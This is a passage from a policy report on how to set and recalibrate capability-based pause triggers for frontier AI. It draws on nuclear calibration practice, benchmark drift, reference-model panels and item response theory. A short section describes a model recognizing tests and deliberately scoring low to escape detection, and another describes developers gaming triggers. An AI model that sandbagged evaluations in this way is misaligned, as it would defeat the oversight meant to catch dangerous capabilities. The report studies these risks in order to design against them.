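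The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next round of tests, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks restore some range, but people have to grade them, and they test judgment as well as programming. Extending the range therefore changes the method, and someone has to establish how the new results relate to the old.

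Anthropic has met the same difficulty in its own safety decisions. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated autonomy tests, so they no longer helped rule out that the model had reached the next capability threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. A survey has no setpoint that an outsider could check, though it may have been the best evidence available.

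### A limit that moves under a valid measurement

Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a trigger metric. It has no maximum, and leaked test answers cannot inflate it. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but crossing the threshold does not trigger a pause.

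The count can stay accurate while its meaning changes, because developers learn to get more ability out of each operation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in mid-2024 would need this many at the end of 2026:

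| Halving time | Reduction over 30 months | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 64-fold | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 13-fold | 7 × 10²³ |
| 14 months | 4-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

The first and last rows use the ends of the study's 95 percent confidence interval. In all three rows, a developer could now match the capability of a model at the original limit with far less than 10²⁵.

Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. The same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, had standard scores ranging from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the effort setting.

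This corresponds to a change in the analytical limit. If engineers at a plant found that a pipe could withstand less pressure than they had assumed, they would have to repeat the safety analysis and change the setpoint. Perfectly accurate transmitters would not help, and calibration records would not have shown the problem.

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category on other grounds, including its test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the category.

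It is less clear whether the limit should go up or down. To keep it matched to a fixed level of ability, the Commission would have to lower it as algorithms improve. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the steady improvement of those models is a reason to raise the limit. Nuclear plants do not have this problem, because the pressure that damages a pipe does not depend on the pressure in the newest plants.

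### How existing frameworks define their triggers

AI companies' frameworks mostly describe a dangerous ability in words and use tests as evidence that a model has reached it. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if, for example, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its automated tests have "indicator thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached such a level.

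That arrangement resembles a plant's, with the verbal description as the analytical limit and the indicator threshold as the setpoint. It helps when a benchmark stops being informative. OpenAI could drop SWE-bench Verified without changing its definition of a dangerous model, whereas a rule that named a score on that benchmark would have become meaningless. The weakness is that no calculation connects the description to the threshold. Nobody can yet derive a benchmark score from a statement about the speed of research the way a plant's engineers can explain why the setpoint is 87 if the limit is 90.

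Some frameworks leave a margin for changes between assessments. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations, or after six months of further improvements to a model. Using effective compute partly corrects for the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given ability, which undermines a fixed compute limit. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework called for early-warning tests to flag models that might reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round of testing.

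Both rules allow for growth in the model between tests, as a plant allows for a pressure that is still rising while the trip takes effect. A drift allowance instead covers the possibility that the same model would score differently next time. If a company tests every six months and stops well short of its limit, its score can still be wrong by 30 points if its testers use the wrong setup.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update that definition. A yearly review is probably often enough for a compute limit, which loses its meaning gradually, but would be slow for a benchmark. For example, METR first published a time horizon for GPT-5 in August 2025 and raised that estimate by 55 percent the following January.

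## Whether AI metrics can have as-found and as-left records

METR made something like an as-found and as-left record in January 2026, when it scored some of the same AI models on both its old and its new tasks. A company with a pause trigger could do this routinely by keeping a set of reference models that nobody retrains or updates, and scoring them on both the old and the new version whenever the test changes.

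### A calibration record for a benchmark

In an invented record for one reference model, the company sets its trigger at 80 percent in January and replaces the questions in July.

| Date | As found | As left |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | | 60 (version 1) |
| July 2026 | 62 (version 1) | 57 (version 2) |

The rise from 60 to 62 corresponds to drift, because neither the model nor the version of the test changed. An update to the test software or a more lenient grader could explain it. The new questions caused the fall from 62 to 57.

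A benchmark has no known correct score to calibrate against, so the company has to adjust the trigger rather than the scores. The reference model now scores 3 points lower than when the company set the trigger, so the trigger should go from 80 to 77. With only the July readings, the company would have moved it to 75, because it would not have known that version 1 was reading 2 points high by July.

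The 2 points could also be due to chance. If the 500 answers were independent random draws, a score near 60 percent would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Testers can measure this error by running the same model twice on the same day, which is much easier than repeating a calibration at a plant.

Nobody appears to have published a scheme like this for pause triggers. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, comes closest. Costa wants anyone who revises a benchmark to link the versions through shared questions or a shared panel of models from different families and from across the old range of scores. Costa also recommends repeated tests of a "sentinel panel" of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. The paper does not discuss triggers. This report combines its proposal with nuclear practice by using such a panel to restate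 a trigger, with a margin calculated as in a drift study.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which designs a unit for metering computing power, provides a precedent for the restating step. If a revision changes every value by the same ratio, the operator only has to publish that ratio. Otherwise, the operator recalculates the whole table and publishes a conversion from the old version to the new.

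### Unchanged models as a check on human judges

Votes on unchanged models have already shown one kind of drift. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

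The same voters became harsher over time, and the rise remained after controls for the language and difficulty of the questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that people grew harder to please as AI improved. Across the whole site, the share rose only from 19.4 to 20.6 percent, because improvements in the newer models largely offset the voters' increasing strictness.

They then tried to remove the drift by estimating the monthly change for each model from votes on other models and subtracting it. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, which is good evidence that reference models can correct a drift that affects all models alike. Votes on which of two answers was better showed no trend in 2024, so a company might also define its trigger as a win rate against a reference model, though this would stop working once new models won nearly every comparison.

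### A margin from eight reference models

One model can't show how much the effect of a revision varies from model to model. Suppose a company has eight, and the new version of the benchmark is somewhat harder:

| Model | Old version | New version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 27 | −4 |
| B | 38 | 31 | −7 |
| C | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| D | 52 | 49 | −3 |
| E | 58 | 49 | −9 |
| F | 63 | 63 | 0 |
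| G | 69 | 64 | −5 |
| H | 74 | 71 | −3 |

The average shift is −4 points and the standard deviation is 3. Under the Cook rule, the average counts as a bias if it exceeds 2.365 × 3 / √8, or 2.5 points, which it does. The 95/95 tolerance factor for eight records is 3.732, so the random part is

3.732 × 3 = 11.2 points

A model that would have scored 80 on the old version could therefore score only 65 on the new one, with 4 points of the drop coming from the bias and 11 from the random part. To keep the same protection, the company would have to lower its trigger from 80 to 65. With 30 reference models and the same spread, the factor would fall to 2.549 and the random part to about 8 points, so the trigger would be 68.

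Even these margins are too small if the models are related. Several may come from the same company or share a training method or much of their training data, so a revision that hurts one probably hurts the others. Counting related models as independent is the same mistake as counting five readings from one calibration as five records. If the eight models are equivalent to only five independent ones, the factor is 5.079, the random part is 15 points and the trigger drops to 61. If they are equivalent to two, the factor is 37.674 and the method gives no usable bound.

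### METR's old and new scores

METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with its old tasks. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the test software, and some were too weak to affect the trend. METR's comparison gives both old and new estimates for seven models, which are the five in the earlier table, Claude Opus 4, whose estimate rose by 18 percent, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose estimate fell by 35 percent.

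Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure the shifts in doublings. The seven shifts average −0.06 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.65. With a tolerance factor of 4.007 for seven records, the bound is 2.6 doublings, or a factor of 6 in either direction. To allow for that much drift, a company with a 10-hour trigger would have to pause at about 1 hour and 40 minutes, which is hardly practical.

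Much of this spread comes from the pattern that older models fell and newer ones rose. Engineers can take that out by fitting a line to the logarithms. For the seven models, with h in minutes, it is roughly

log₂(new h) = 1.26 × log₂(old h) − 1.53

The line converts a three-hour trigger on the old scale to a four-hour trigger on the new one. GPT-5's new estimate would have crossed an unconverted three-hour trigger, but after the conversion GPT-5 is below the trigger on both scales.

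The scatter around the line is still large. A model with an old horizon of three hours has a 95 percent chance of landing between about two and eight hours on the new scale. A company that wanted to be almost sure of catching such a model would have to set its pause threshold at two hours, which GPT-5 would exceed.

Costa fitted a similar line to seven models and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The slope may be lower because METR had corrected its curve fitting in the meantime. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same number. Costa calculates that a departure from 1 can be reliably detected with seven models only if it is at least about 25 percent, and that detecting a 10 percent departure would take 31 models. Thirty-one is close to the 30 records Indiana Michigan Power requires for a drift study, and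 more than twice the number of models METR re-scored.

### Linking tests with item response theory

Schools and examination boards face the same problem when they replace exam questions. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), they typically link versions of an exam through shared questions or shared test-takers. In AI testing, every model can answer every question, so the models can be the shared test-takers.

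The usual tool is item response theory, in which testers estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the three-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If guessing is impossible, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. With four answers to choose from and a c of 0.25, the chance is 62.5 percent.

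The formula does not fix a zero point. If testers add 1 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predicted chances stay the same. The scales of two tests analyzed separately therefore can't be compared until something common to both tests links them.

For example, if the questions on an old test all have difficulty 0, an a of 1 and no guessing, a score of 80 percent corresponds to an ability of 1.39. If results from the reference models place the new questions at difficulty 0.5 on the same scale, a model of that ability should score 71 percent, so the trigger moves from 80 to 71. A model that scored 50 percent on the old test should score 38 percent on the new one, a loss of 12 points instead of 9, so subtracting one constant from every score would not reproduce the change.

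Shared questions are a poor link if their answers have leaked, because they become easier only for newer models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a benchmark in different languages. It links them through the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty rankings, then tests each of the other questions for a change in difficulty. The same check might help testers compare older and newer models, but it would fail if most of the questions had leaked, including the supposedly stable ones.

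### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies a similar formula to entire benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as one large question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had taken several of the same benchmarks to link them all. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

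Epoch AI defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model at 150 should score 72 percent on ARC-AGI and 59 percent on WeirdML. A company could in principle use this to replace a trigger of 72 percent on ARC-AGI with a trigger of 59 percent on WeirdML.

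A single number does not describe a model very well. Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A company worried about one dangerous skill would need an index for that skill. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, and they can rank models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167.

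Epoch AI changed the calculation in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method produces a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark, and Epoch AI reports the average of that range as the score, with a 90 percent interval. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the revision moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

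However, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, 3 points higher than Lee's. The new method may explain part of the difference, and new data the rest. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so a model's score can shift when others are added, even if its own results stay the same. A trigger set at 168 would have tripped without a new model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 3 points is about eleven weeks of progress.

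Saturation also affects the index. Its formula cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1 and 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) objects to this in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of replacement values matters because the formula uses odds, and the odds at 99.9 percent are about ten times the odds at 99 percent. Epoch AI limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

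Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which adds its internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that the company publishes the results only as a plot, so the writer had to extract the values from it. Private benchmarks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation or check how a revision changed it.

### No outside standard

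Technicians can test a transmitter by applying a known pressure, but there is no known amount of ability with which to test a benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly contrasts benchmarks with temperature, whose scale is based on physical reference points such as the freezing of water. Of the roughly 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed, only 38 percent tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

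Reference models can show that a test has become harder, but not that 80 percent was the right trigger in the first place. If the original trigger was too high, every restated version will be too high as well. The company can still use reference models to keep the trigger where it was originally set, but it would need separate evidence that models become dangerous near its limit, just as a plant needs its safety analysis.

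### New models and withdrawn ones

A bound from eight old models covers the next model only if that model resembles them, and companies build new models to be different. The strongest of the old models matter most. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers predicted models' results from comparisons with reference models. The predictions were much worse without the strongest reference models than without the weakest.

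The old questions may still be too easy to measure a model that outperforms the whole panel. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new questions near the limit of such a model's ability and adding them to the same scale.

Testers could also calibrate the test on the new model itself. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each new version of an AI agent gets its own calibration, because an update can change the style of the agent's answers and therefore how accurately the usual evaluator grades them. Testers grade a fresh sample of the new version's work with both that evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, and measure the difference. This is closer to nuclear practice than using a margin from old models, since technicians calibrate each transmitter individually. It takes more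 work, and the result is only as good as the trusted procedure.

The panel also shrinks as companies withdraw old models. METR ran two models, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, on its new tasks before they became unavailable, but only with its old software. Open-weight models avoid this problem, which is why Costa recommends them. However, none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's audit had a METR time horizon, and a panel without the best closed models may lack the most important references. A company bound by a trigger can solve the problem for its own models by keeping them and the software needed to run them, but outside testers would need a promise of access.

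### Training toward the test

Instrument errors can have a consistent direction, but not because the instrument's maker gains from them. AI developers, by contrast, want high scores on public benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that some developers optimize for these benchmarks, so its index may overrate their models. A company should treat such an error as a bias.

The reference models can help measure how much of a new model's score came from training toward the old test, because they cannot have trained on answers that leaked after they were finished. Suppose the testers write fresh questions, and the reference models score 4 points lower on them than on the old test, while a new model scores 12 points lower. The extra 8 points may be what the new model had gained from training toward the old test, though the new questions might also happen to suit it less.

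A pause trigger can reverse the incentive, so that the company may prefer a low score. It could get one by using poor test software or setting too low a limit on the model's reasoning. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a single additional solved task is almost enough to keep a new model on METR's trend. If results depend on so few tasks, a company could also lower its model's horizon by avoiding training in the subjects those tasks cover. The company should therefore not be the only one to choose the setup or run the test.

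The model itself may also cause an error by recognizing a test and behaving differently, perhaps doing worse on purpose, whereas a pressure transmitter responds to a test pump just as it responds to the reactor. If only the newest models do this, re-scoring older models will not reveal it, and a margin based on past shifts will not cover it. Testers can make the tasks look like ordinary work and compare the results with what the model does for its users. That should catch crude cases, but a capable enough model might recognize the disguised tests as well.

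### Growth between tests

The quantity behind an AI metric can change a lot between tests. Using its new tasks, METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, which means it quadruples in about six months. If the limit is 40 hours and a company tests every six months, it has to act when the measured horizon reaches about 10 hours, because the horizon could otherwise pass the limit before the next test. With monthly tests, it could wait until about 32 hours.

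The company needs an allowance for the error in converting between test versions, in addition to the one for drift. Testing more often reduces the allowance for growth but not the conversion error.

The calculation also assumes smooth progress. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record on the Epoch index by 5 points in a single release, which is more than four months of progress at the recent average rate. If a trigger had been set between those two scores, testing only at release would have been too late, so the company has to test during training as well.

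### Alternatives to a restated number

If a company cannot convert its trigger reliably, it could give it an expiry date. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) shows how short the period might have to be. Its developers selected questions on which the models available on August 24, 2026 would score between 46.9 and 74.6 percent. By October 14, only 29 of 108 models were in that band and 22 were above it, with the best at 91.6 percent. The test could still separate models, but the description of what a score meant was already out of date. An expiry date forces someone to review the trigger, but letting the old limit simply lapse is dangerous because the company then gains by putting off the review. A safer rule would stop new training runs until there is a new trigger.

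Shorter retest intervals help with fast growth, but they require more testing capacity, and METR already skips some models for lack of it. They also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent chance of tripping the trigger by mistake, twelve monthly tests have a 46 percent chance of doing so at least once. Triggers based on the speed of progress may be more prone to false alarms. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method could detect a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases where there was none.

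With several unlike metrics, a company depends less on the errors of any one of them. Suppose each of three independent metrics has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm:

| Rule | Chance of missing the model | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if any one trips | 0.8% | 14% |
| Pause if two of three trip | 10% | 0.7% |

Reactors use rules like the second, partly because a needless shutdown is costly. The right rule for a pause depends on how much worse it would be to miss a model than to stop unnecessarily. Both results assume independence, which is doubtful for AI metrics, as it is for identical transmitters that drift together. Two forecasts or indexes are not independent checks if they draw on the same tests, and in Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon program.

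A company could also leave the decision to experts, who can take account of a changed test or an unusual model in a way that isn't possible with a fixed number. The forecasting site Manifold does this on a small scale in its question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, where the person who settles the question may adjust the scores if a revision changes their meaning. But the experts' own standards could drift. The Arena voters became harder to impress as models improved, and experts who work with powerful models every day might likewise come to see a dangerous ability as ordinary. They could check for this by grading work from unlabeled reference models alongside the new model's, and seeing whether they rate the same reference work as less impressive than they did a year earlier.
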